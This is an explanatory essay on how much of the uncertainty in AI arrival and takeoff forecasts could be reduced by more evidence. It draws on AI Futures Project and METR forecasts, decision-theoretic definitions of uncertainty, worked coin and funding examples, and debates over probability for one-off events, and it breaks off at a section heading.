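# Reducible and irreducible uncertainty in AI timeline forecasts, and how much forecasting effort is worth

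## What AI timeline forecasts are and why their uncertainty is divided

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. The milestone might be broad, such as outperforming people at nearly all office work, or narrow, such as writing all the code at a leading AI company. A takeoff forecast covers the period that follows, called takeoff, when AI progress speeds up because AI does the research. Forecasters usually measure takeoff from the full automation of AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

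Both kinds of forecast are very uncertain. Better measurements would remove some of the uncertainty, but some would probably remain however much anyone studied the question. Forecasters and the people who pay for forecasts would like to know how much of it could be removed.

### Arrival and takeoff

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, defines two milestones that mark where arrival ends and takeoff begins. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would give up its human software engineers rather than stop coding with AI. The Superhuman AI Researcher normally comes later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the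 world's best human researchers without any AI. Both definitions depend on a choice a company would make, which ties them to real work but means that nobody can look up whether a milestone has been reached as they would a test score.

The two milestones differ mostly in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which explains the group's simulation, treats this skill as separate from coding. An Automated Coder lets a company build its experiments faster, but the company still has to know which ones are worth running.

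Evidence about arrival can be weak evidence about takeoff. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the findings as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research soon but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards.

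Davidson reasons about a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. For progress to keep accelerating without extra computing power, every link in the loop has to be strong. Davidson thought the assessment showed that the first link was much stronger than he had believed. He learned less about the second, because researchers could still run short of computing power for their experiments.

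### Why forecasters give a distribution

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Later that year they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians (the dates with half the probability on either side) were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the team, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, knowing that many details were individually unlikely.

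The most likely year and the median differ because the curves are lopsided. A future milestone cannot arrive before today but could arrive decades from now, so the curve has a long right-hand tail. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* discusses one of Daniel Kokotajlo's curves, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Most listeners who are told only "four years" will assume a range of three to five.

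In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published three forecasts for the Automated Coder, all of which assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

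The early ends of these ranges lie five months apart and the late ends forty years apart. Kokotajlo and Halstead agree exactly on the date by which there is a one-in-ten chance, which nobody could guess from their medians. (By November the group thought even a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown.)

### Extrapolating, simulating and asking

The simplest way to make such a forecast is to extend a trend. The best-known trend is in time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is measured. METR pays professionals to attempt well-specified tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. AI agents then try the same tasks. Analysts fit a curve showing how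 an agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and an agent with a two-hour horizon often needs far less than two hours.

METR's first measurements, in early 2025, put the horizon's doubling time at about seven months. To forecast a date, a forecaster extends this trend and decides what horizon the milestone requires, which is difficult. Kokotajlo, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would take a hundred-year horizon. Going from a month to a century takes about ten doublings, so at the seven-month pace the choice of threshold alone can move a forecast by about six years. METR also warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were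 unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simple version uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's middle guesses are that uplift is 2 today, that "uplift minus one" doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. His overall median in the table is six months earlier because his final forecast also draws on other methods and his own judgement.

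A plain extrapolation leaves out anything that might change the trend. Growth in computing power could slow as chips, investment or energy run short, while AI that does research could speed up progress. The AI Futures Project's model includes both influences in a simulation. Each run draws a value for each unknown quantity from a range the forecaster thinks credible, then simulates when each milestone arrives. The forecast is the spread of dates across many runs. Because the runs continue past full automation, they also produce a takeoff forecast, with outcomes ranging from a leap to superintelligence within months to a fizzle that ends only when more computing power becomes available.

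Only some of the values in the equations are based on data, and the modellers call the rest intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model because a single parameter, which governs whether successive doublings of time horizon get easier, can shift its date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Modellers also adjust the output by hand. In December 2025 Lifland's simulation gave a 43% chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years, and he raised it to 60%, largely because the model ignored the automation of hardware and of the wider economy. *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier document from the same group, the AI Futures Project, defends such use of judgement because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively".

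The remaining method is to ask people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, the public, and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events). The survey asked about artificial general intelligence, which the institute defined as AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all economically useful non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Because these years depend on that assumption, the overall chance of arrival by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

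Surveys can also cover takeoff. METR (2025) reported one in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 in the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in how well developers use it. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Suppose somebody has bent a coin and is about to toss it once. A stranger who cannot tell which side the bend favours will put the chance of heads at 50%. Part of this uncertainty is ignorance about the coin, which the stranger could reduce by watching practice tosses. But even a person who knew that the coin landed heads 70% of the time would not know how this toss would land. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and uncertainty that people attribute to chance in the process itself is called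 aleatoric.

The coin's uncertainty can be divided exactly. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and every probability of heads from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, then the variance of the result, a standard measure of spread, is 1/4. Ignorance of the coin's bias accounts for 1/12, and the other 1/6 would remain, on average, for someone who had watched the coin land a million times.

The words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" come from *alea*, Latin for a game of dice, and *episteme*, Greek for knowledge. The distinction is nearly as old as the mathematics of probability. Its seventeenth-century founders studied games of chance, and their successors soon applied the same arithmetic to the credibility of witnesses. In the nineteenth century, Poisson and Cournot wanted separate terms for the chance of an event and the strength of a belief about it. Risk analysts and engineers later adopted the current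 terms. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) cites papers by Hora (1996) and by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009).

In machine learning, the distinction spread after Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. Gal ran a neural network many times on the same input, switching off a different random set of its units each time, and used the variation among the outputs to estimate the model's uncertainty. The following year, Alex Kendall and Gal built image-analysis networks that estimated both uncertainty from noise in the image and uncertainty in the model itself. More training data would remove only the second kind.

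Hüllermeier and Waegeman follow the usual practice of calling epistemic uncertainty reducible and aleatoric uncertainty irreducible. They compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person might be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can settle only the second. They later ask what "reducible" means, which makes the division less clear. Adding more examples of the same kind may leave two overlapping groups impossible to tell apart, while adding one measurement to each example separates them completely. Similarly, practice tosses of the bent coin can't settle how the next throw will land, but film of the coin leaving the hand might.

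So the equation needs testing before anyone relies on it for AI, where each milestone arrives only once and there are no repeated trials to observe. Decision theory offers another starting point. It defines irreducible uncertainty as the expected loss that would remain after seeing all the evidence from a stated source.

### A funder's choice

If no study could reduce most of the uncertainty in AI timelines, money is better spent on plans that work across many dates than on sharper forecasts. But paying for evidence first could save a funder from an expensive mistake if that evidence would reduce a good deal of the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that someone who must decide immediately may have no use for the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. It matters when a person can wait or gather more information.

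Forethought argues that the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until the events happen, and that planners should therefore hedge. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved quickly in November 2026, chiefly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, and this counts against such a sweeping view. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible readings even for the researchers who saw it. Uncertainty that a company could reduce by looking at its own records may be irreducible for a funder who has only public benchmarks and surveys.

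Suppose that in early 2027 a funder who wants the arrival of advanced AI to go well must choose between giving grants to existing teams that can finish useful work within a year or two and building capacity for later. Building capacity means training students, founding organisations and starting new research fields, which Forethought lists among the things that can bring large benefits but only after a number of years. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in late 2027, the students will still be in training. If it arrives in 2040, the fast grants will have answered questions about systems long out of use, and the funder will have missed a decade of growth in the number of people able to do the work.

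The funder could also spend some of the budget on forecasting before choosing. The decision is due in early 2027, which rules out much otherwise worthwhile research because the results would come too late. METR typically needs at least a week or two to run a new model through its time-horizon tasks, so one more data point could arrive in time. Kokotajlo has wished for a series of high-quality studies of coding uplift, one every six months for several years, but a funder who commissioned that series now would have to choose before the second study came in.

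## Defining the irreducible part as expected loss

Uncertainty matters to the funder in early 2027 because it could lead to a bad choice. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) bases its definition of uncertainty on this idea. The paper is about machine-learning models, but its definition applies to any forecaster who has beliefs and a decision to make.

### Uncertainty as the loss from the best action

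Call the unknown quantity z. It might be the year in which a milestone arrives. The forecaster's beliefs about z form a probability distribution, p, and a loss function gives a number for how badly each action a turns out for each possible value of z. Since the forecaster cannot see z, the sensible course is to average the loss over p and take the action with the lowest average. The uncertainty in the forecaster's beliefs is that lowest average:

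h[p] = min over a of E[loss(a, z)]

Here E is the average under p. The measure of uncertainty therefore follows from the loss function, so two people with different stakes can measure different amounts of uncertainty in the same beliefs.

Suppose the action is to name a single year and the loss is the square of the error. The best year to name is the mean of the distribution, because it minimizes the average squared error. The average squared distance from the mean is the variance, so in this case h is the variance.

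Suppose the action is to publish a whole distribution, and the loss is minus the logarithm (in base 2) of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and one eighth gives a loss of 3 bits. If a forecaster believes p but publishes a, their expected loss is the Shannon entropy of p, −Σ p(z) log p(z), plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when a and p are the same. The best action is therefore to publish p, and h is then the entropy of p.

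Both numbers describe beliefs, which can be wrong. In the August forecasts for the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo was much less uncertain than Lifland, but that doesn't show which of them was closer to the truth. Bickford Smith and colleagues measure accuracy separately from uncertainty. Once z can be observed, they score a forecast by the loss its chosen action caused, and an overconfident forecaster's average score will be well above h.

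### How much new evidence would remove

Let the forecaster gather m new pieces of evidence before acting. Beliefs move from p to some new distribution p′, and uncertainty moves from h[p] to h[p′]. Nobody knows beforehand what the evidence will show, so the definition averages over the possibilities:

expected uncertainty reduction = h[p] − E[h[p′]]

As m grows without bound, this reduction approaches a limit, which is the reducible part of the uncertainty. The irreducible part is the expected loss that remains, E[h[p∞]], where p∞ is the forecaster's belief after infinite evidence.

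Strictly, the average runs over the evidence that the source would really produce. Forecasters don't know that either, so in practice they average over what their own beliefs imply. For the stranger with the bent coin, who thinks every bias equally likely, the variance starts at 1/4, and m practice tosses reduce it on average by

(1/12) × m/(m + 2)

Tosses can reduce the stranger's expected squared loss by at most 1/12, which leaves the 1/6 from the earlier coin example. One toss removes 1/36, and ten tosses remove five-sixths of the reducible 1/12. With logarithmic loss, the stranger starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, of which about 0.28 is reducible and 0.72 irreducible. The reducible share is therefore 33% with squared loss and 28% with logarithmic loss, and neither figure is more correct.

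For squared error, the split is an identity known as the law of total variance. It holds for a forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

variance now = expected variance after the evidence + variance of the revised mean

The last term is the reducible part. In words, it is how far forecasters think their own mean date is likely to move.

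Suppose a company is about to publish a report on its internal use of AI. A forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the report will point to fast progress, in which case their mean arrival date will be 2029 with a standard deviation of 2 years. Otherwise it will be 2037 with a standard deviation of 8 years. The two variances are 4 and 64, which average 34. Each mean is four years from their average of 2033, which adds 4 squared, or 16. The variance today is therefore 50, and the report would remove about a third of it on average. The typical error (the square root of the variance) would fall from 7.1 years to 5.8, a smaller proportional drop.

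If the report points to slow progress, the forecaster's variance will rise from 50 to 64. *Uncertainty reduction* can be negative for a particular piece of news, and *Changes in Utility as Information*, a paper by the statistician Morris DeGroot, treats this as a common experience. The expected reduction is never negative for a Bayesian who averages over their own beliefs, but the true average can be negative. Someone who wrongly believes that a fair coin nearly always lands heads will usually become more uncertain as they watch it, and their forecasts will improve.

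### What has to be fixed first

We can quantify the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty only after we specify a loss function, a method of updating and a source of evidence. The earlier coin example shows why the loss function matters.

How a forecaster updates matters because people and machines learn different amounts from the same data. A forecaster who skims the company's report has less reducible uncertainty, relative to that report, than one who can work out everything it implies. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) extends the idea by showing how predictive uncertainty can change with a learner's model and computing power as well as its data. Similarly, a human forecaster might reduce their expected loss by thinking more carefully about evidence they already have.

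Bickford Smith and colleagues call the evidence source a "data-acquisition policy", meaning whatever determines which data arrive. The choice of source stops mattering in the long run only if the model is entirely correct, the updating is exact, and the data cover every kind of input that could be relevant. They consider these requirements very strict, and forecasters of AI progress are far from meeting them.

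### Where the definition comes from

The ideas behind this definition are about sixty years old. DeGroot measured uncertainty by the lowest achievable expected loss in a 1962 paper on sequential experiments, and Philip Dawid set out the variance and entropy cases in a 1998 technical report. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* covered the expected value of sample information, which is how much a decision would improve, on average, if the decision-maker first saw a limited amount of evidence. For a forecaster who updates exactly by Bayes' rule and predicts the new data from their own beliefs, the expected value of sample information equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

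The value of a study is at most the expected value of perfect information, which is the average improvement from learning z itself before choosing. A study that costs more than this is not worth buying. A low limit is therefore a good reason to turn a study down, but a high limit is only a weak reason to accept one, because a poor study might be worth much less than the limit.

DeGroot also found a case where the loss function does not matter. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that one experiment is more informative than another if it lowers expected uncertainty at least as much under every concave measure of uncertainty, a family that includes variance and entropy. This happens exactly when someone could produce the weaker experiment's results from the stronger one's by adding noise or discarding information. For example, METR's full findings about Anthropic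 are at least as useful as the redacted version for every decision, because Anthropic made the redacted version from the full one. Public benchmarks and expert surveys have no such relationship, so which is better evidence depends on the decision.

### The usual formula in machine learning

Most machine-learning researchers split uncertainty with a formula that Gal and co-workers popularised:

epistemic = H[p(z)] − E[H[p(z | θ)]]

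H is entropy and θ stands for the model's parameters. The formula takes the total entropy of a prediction and subtracts the average entropy that would remain for someone who knew θ. The subtracted term is meant to be the aleatoric uncertainty. With the bent coin, θ is the probability of heads, and the formula gives the same 0.28 and 0.72 bits as before.

But suppose the coin is actually fair. Enough tosses will convince the stranger of this, and the next toss will still be as uncertain as the first, so the true long-run reduction is zero. The figure of 0.28 was an average over all the coins the stranger thought possible, and the actual coin was only one of them.

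Researchers usually want to know how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. The formula estimates this by using the model's current beliefs to simulate those data, which is why Bickford Smith and colleagues call its terms estimators. If the beliefs are based on very little evidence, the estimate can be badly wrong.

They tested this with two models simple enough to calculate exactly. One predicted tosses of a fair coin, and the other predicted draws from a bell curve with a mean and variance of 1, both treated as unknown. They gave the models 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations, compared the formula's result with the actual entropy reduction from unlimited data, and averaged the squared errors over 50 repeats. The match could be poor with few observations, but it improved with more. Both models were certain to converge on the truth eventually, so the errors came only from the shortage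 of data.

Take a stranger who at first considers every bias of the bent coin equally likely, and then happens to see equal numbers of heads and tails. The formula's epistemic term is 0.28 bits before any tosses, 0.06 after ten, 0.007 after a hundred and less than 0.001 after a thousand. If the coin is fair, the correct value is zero at every stage. AI forecasters have few past milestones to learn from, so they are much closer to the start of that sequence than to the end.

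In the same simulations, the formula did better as an estimate of how much the model would learn about its parameters from the next observation alone. The paper suggests that this is why the formula works well for choosing which data to collect next, a task in which only the near future matters. It also cites earlier experiments in which assuming that all the uncertainty would disappear would have been more accurate than using the formula.

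Other evidence suggests that the two terms are hard to separate in practice. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* cites Mucsányi and colleagues' tests of twelve methods for estimating them. In every method, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Some of this correlation could be real, since an unfamiliar input may also be noisy, but two estimates correlated at 0.999 are hardly measuring different things.

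Under the formula, uncertainty can also move from aleatoric to epistemic without shrinking. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two independent random bits, which can be pictured as a hidden switch and a coin under a cup. Knowing the switch's position would not help anyone guess the coin, so all the uncertainty about the coin counts as aleatoric. Then a sensor reveals whether the two match. The coin is still a fifty-fifty guess, so the reading alone has not reduced expected loss. But anyone who also knew the switch's position would now know the coin, so the whole bit of uncertainty counts as epistemic.

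### A defence of the older vocabulary

Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the labels can change but would still keep them. They treat "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as relative to a setting, which consists of the available inputs, the possible outcomes, the models under consideration and the process that generates the data. In their example, an extra measurement separated two overlapping groups. This removed aleatoric uncertainty but added some epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data. They quote Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's condition that the terms be "defined within the confines of a model of analysis".

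*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) builds this relativity into its mathematics for requests whose intent is unclear. Uncertainty that is irreducible given only the request may fall once the intent is known, and the paper calls that part specification uncertainty. Sale and colleagues, whom Alamri and colleagues quote, defend the old pair of terms more strongly and blame its alleged failures on "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

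This is a fair answer to the complaint that the terms are ambiguous, as long as people state the setting. But stating it in full already supplies much of what the decision-theoretic definition requires. It is a weaker answer to the other complaint from Bickford Smith and colleagues, that two words are used for too many different quantities. They find writers using "aleatoric" for the entropy left after endless data, the spread in the training data, the spread in the test data and the average in the usual formula. These quantities can all differ within a single setting.

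The term "epistemic" has a similar problem. ICLR Blogposts describe a learner who has narrowed the possibilities to two, equivalent to a coin with either two heads or two tails. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the remaining models call it maximal here, while those who define it by how many models remain call it close to zero. Specifying a loss function and an evidence source resolves the disagreement. If both coins are equally likely, one practice toss reduces the variance from 1/4 to zero.

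### Three meanings of perfect information

People who call uncertainty irreducible usually mean that even perfect information would not remove it. But "perfect information" could mean unlimited data from one source, exact knowledge of a model's parameters, or knowledge of the outcome itself.

Endless tosses of the bent coin reveal its bias, so having endless data leaves the same uncertainty as knowing the parameters. Young constructs a case where the two differ. A machine has two dials and a hidden switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. The left dial shows random coin flips regardless of the switch, and the right dial shows the switch's position. Someone has to predict the right dial but can only read the left one.

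Reading the left dial a million times would remove none of this person's uncertainty, but reading the right dial once or knowing the switch's setting would remove all of it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and how data is acquired, and divides epistemic uncertainty into the part that more of the same data would remove and the part that only a different source would remove. A funder who has only public benchmarks and surveys may be in much the same position as the person reading the left dial.

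A forecaster who knew the arrival year could name it and have a squared error of zero, so nothing would be irreducible under that loss function. Practical decisions are different, because some of the loss would remain even if the decision-maker knew the year.

Suppose a company's security team wants to be ready for AI that is very good at breaking into computer systems. It has to choose now between a quick upgrade and a thorough one that takes years. The losses, in made-up units, are:

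| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Quick upgrade | 6 | 5 |
| Thorough upgrade | 10 | 1 |

The team thinks there is a 40% chance of early arrival. Its expected loss is 5.4 with the quick upgrade and 4.6 with the thorough one, so it chooses the thorough one, and h is 4.6. If it could first learn whether arrival would be early, it would choose the quick upgrade if so and the thorough one if not. Its expected loss would then be 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1, or 3.

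Perfect information is therefore worth 1.6 to the team. The other 3 units of expected loss would remain even with perfect information, because a team that was certain of early arrival would still lose 6. It would have no time to do anything better.

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, leave out this unavoidable loss. They define the cost of uncertainty as how much worse the decision-maker expects to do than someone who knows the truth, also called the expected value of perfect information. By their measure, the team's uncertainty is 1.6, and anyone who knows the outcome has none. With squared error the two definitions are equivalent, since someone who knows the truth loses nothing. They also give the same value for a study to a Bayesian decision-maker, because the expected loss includes the unavoidable 3 units before the study and, on average, after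 it. But for a decision like the team's, calling all the remaining expected loss "irreducible uncertainty" would be misleading, because the team would incur part of it even if it knew the outcome.

The same calculation gives the value of an imperfect study. If a study correctly identifies early or late arrival 80% of the time, the team's expected loss after reading it is 3.8. The study is worth 0.8, half as much as perfect information.

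If another study could move the team's probability of early arrival only from 40% to 35% or 45%, it would slightly reduce the forecast's variance but be worth nothing to the team, which would switch to the quick upgrade only above 50%. Frankel and Kamenica make the same point with a cutoff of one half, where moving from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth far more than moving from 0.51 to 0.9 because only the first move changes what the person does.

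### Evidence that arrives in time

The stranger can watch any number of practice tosses without seeing the toss in question. But anyone who keeps reading the news will eventually learn that an AI milestone has arrived, if it ever does. If "endless data" includes that news, practically all uncertainty about AI timelines is reducible, but this definition is no use to a team that had to choose its upgrade years earlier.

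So for a timeline forecast the evidence source needs a decision date, like the funder's early 2027. The expected loss still there on the day is irreducible for that decision, even if a later study would remove most of it. A later date can only help a forecaster who makes good use of evidence, but it may cost the decision-maker something to wait. (Whether a one-off event also contains chance that no earlier evidence could remove is a separate dispute.)

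A decision date also limits how much evidence anyone can collect. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the similar practical point that nobody has infinite data. They advise giving less weight to the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, and instead estimating how much a finite amount of data is expected to reduce uncertainty. This estimate gets harder as the amount of data grows, because both the imagined data and the imagined updating are likely to differ more from what would really happen.

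The two quantities can differ greatly. Suppose each reading in the machine example had a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming from the right dial. Endless readings would remove all the uncertainty, so all of it would count as reducible under the infinite-data split, but ten readings would remove only about 1% of it on average.

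## Whether the split makes sense for an event that happens once

The phrase "the uncertainty that would remain after endless tosses" has a clear meaning for a bent coin, because anyone who doubts an estimate of that uncertainty can keep tossing. Full automation of AI research will happen at most once. A forecaster who calls 80% of their uncertainty about its date irreducible therefore seems to be describing repeated trials that nobody will ever run.

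### Chance without repetition

Frequentists hold that a probability is the proportion of cases in which something happens over a long run of trials. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) applies this even to radioactive decay, the usual example of chance in a single object. Physicists can say how likely one atom is to decay in the next hour only because they can measure many atoms of the same kind, and according to the paper the figure has no further empirical meaning for the single atom. People may still attach a subjective likelihood to a one-off event, but the paper does not count this as probability in the scientific sense. By that standard no timeline forecast is scientific, whether or not anyone divides it up. (Nor are climate projections, which Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) also describes as one-off.)

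*Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* argues the reverse. A patient deciding whether to accept a medical risk will face it once, and has to treat the published rate as their own chance. Appealing to long runs doesn't avoid single-case probabilities either. A thousand tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly give between 400 and 600 heads, but "almost certainly" is itself a probability about a single run.

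This seems a good answer to anyone who objects to assigning probabilities to single events. It gives less support to the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, because a person placing a bet needs only one probability and never has to say how much of their doubt is due to chance.

Many people feel that a single event can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) give the example of the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Whether he was inside was already settled, though the planners didn't know the answer, while the raid's success seemed more like a matter of chance. Someone thinking about AI might similarly separate the difficulty of the remaining technical problems, which is already fixed, from the possibility that a war will interrupt the supply of chips. This intuition doesn't measure how much of the uncertainty is of each kind.

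A person who knows that a coin is fair and a stranger who considers every bias equally likely both give heads a probability of 1/2. For two heads in a row, the person who knows the coin says 1/4, while the stranger says 1/3 because one head would lead the stranger to expect another. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) uses this principle to test whether an image classifier is unsure because a drawing is ambiguous or because it has seen too few examples. The test requires a joint prediction about several outcomes because a single prediction cannot distinguish the two cases. The first arrival of advanced AI can happen only once, so this test cannot be applied to forecasts of it.

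### Two models behind one forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of arrival is the same every year and is equally likely to be 5% or 20%.

If the yearly chance is p, the waiting time has a mean of 1/p years and a variance of (1 − p)/p². At 5% the mean is 20 years and the variance 380. At 20% they are 5 years and 20. The average of the two variances is 200. Each mean lies 7.5 years from their average of 12.5, which adds 7.5 squared, or about 56. By the law of total variance:

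256 (variance now) = 200 (left once the rate is known) + 56 (removed by learning the rate)

Only 22% of the variance is reducible, so learning the true rate would cut a forecaster's typical error from 16 years to about 14.

Now suppose another forecaster models AI progress as a car driving exactly one mile a year towards a milestone that is an unknown whole number of miles away. This forecaster gives a 12.5% chance that the milestone is one mile away, 10.4% that it is two, 8.7% that it is three, and so on, matching the lottery model's probabilities for the same numbers of years. The two models then give identical forecasts of the date, with an even chance of arrival within six years and a 90% chance within 32. But in the road model, a survey of the road would reveal the exact date, so all of the variance is reducible.

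The date AI arrives won't show which model was right, because the two models agree on the probability of each year. If AI arrives in the eighth year, for example, both models gave that year a probability of 3.8%, so a person who was undecided between them should remain equally undecided. Even someone sure of the lottery model would learn little about the rate, since an arrival in the eighth year raises the probability of the 20% rate only from 50% to 55%. *On Individual Risk* similarly asks whether the outcome of a one-off event could in any sense justify the 55% probability of success that a US president gave it.

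Measurements of AI progress could distinguish the models. They should show the remaining distance shrinking by a mile each year if the road model is right, but would not help predict the date if the lottery model is right.

Many models fall between these two. Suppose the milestone needs ten discoveries, made one after another, and the waits for them are independent, each with a mean and standard deviation of two years. The total wait averages 20 years, as in the 5% lottery, but its standard deviation is about 6 years instead of 19, because short and long waits partly cancel out. How much of the uncertainty is irreducible therefore depends on whether the milestone needs one big idea or many small ones.

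### Determinists and believers in chance

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and could analyse all this information. Nothing would be uncertain to it. On this determinist view, all uncertainty is epistemic, and "chance" is a name for details people haven't measured.

*Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a half-joking post on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to coin flips, dice and sensor noise. It names quantum measurement as the only candidate for real randomness, and points out that some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic. One reader estimated in reply that forecasts of the paths of gas atoms would fail after 30 or 40 collisions if they ignored the gravitational effect of moving one electron's mass by a Planck length (far smaller than an atomic nucleus) at the edge of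 the visible universe. An air molecule has that many collisions in less than ten billionths of a second. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes theoretical systems whose future even Laplace's all-knowing "demon" could not work out.

Determinism could be true without making any difference to a funder. The present state of the world might already fix the date when AI arrives, even if no study could discover that date. All the uncertainty would then be epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, but hardly any of it would be reducible.

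Defenders of objective chance hold that some probabilities are facts about the world. The philosopher Karl Popper rejected the frequency theory partly because he wanted to make sense of the decay of a single atom. He proposed that a physical situation has a propensity, a tendency to produce a given result, even if it occurs only once. If the arrival of AI has such a propensity, there is a fact about how much of the uncertainty is chance.

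That answer would still depend on the date. The chance in 2020 that AI would arrive by 2030 may differ from the chance in 2026, after several years of investment and discoveries. A believer in propensities therefore has to specify a date, much as a funder has to specify a decision date. They also cannot infer the propensity from the forecast. They can insist that the lottery model or the road model is closer to the truth, but they need the same evidence as everyone else to find out which.

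### Judging that cases are alike

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that probabilities were degrees of belief and that all uncertainty came from lack of knowledge. He still had to explain why it is useful to talk about a coin's unknown chance of heads.

His explanation starts with a person who judges a series of tosses to be exchangeable, which means that the order of the results makes no difference to the probability of the series. Heads-heads-tails, for example, is as probable as tails-heads-heads. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series exchangeable must have the same beliefs about the tosses as someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads and that the tosses are independent once that chance is known. The unknown chance is the proportion of heads in the long run. The split of the stranger's variance into 1/12 and 1/6 therefore follows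 from beliefs about tosses alone, without assuming that chance is a physical property of the coin.

De Finetti replaces physical repetition with a judgement that cases are alike, but he still needs more than one case. A series of one event is trivially exchangeable, so the theorem has no useful implications for it.

A handful of cases may not be enough either. Suppose two companies are racing to automate AI research, exactly one will get there first, and a forecaster has no idea which. The two results are exchangeable, but an unknown chance of winning shared by both companies can't describe them. If each company won independently with the same fixed chance, there would sometimes be two winners or none.

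The judgement can also be wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman imagine a coin whose bias might suddenly change because somebody swaps it for another. Past tosses would then be a poor guide to future ones, and even the estimate of uncertainty would be unreliable. For AI, the equivalent of the swap might be when AI starts doing most of the research.

De Finetti later allowed for partial exchangeability, in which cases of the same type are interchangeable and cases of other types provide weaker evidence. This fits AI better, since a forecaster might learn something from the history of aviation without treating aircraft and AI as interchangeable. The forecaster still has to decide how much that history should affect the AI forecast.

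### A split that depends on the model

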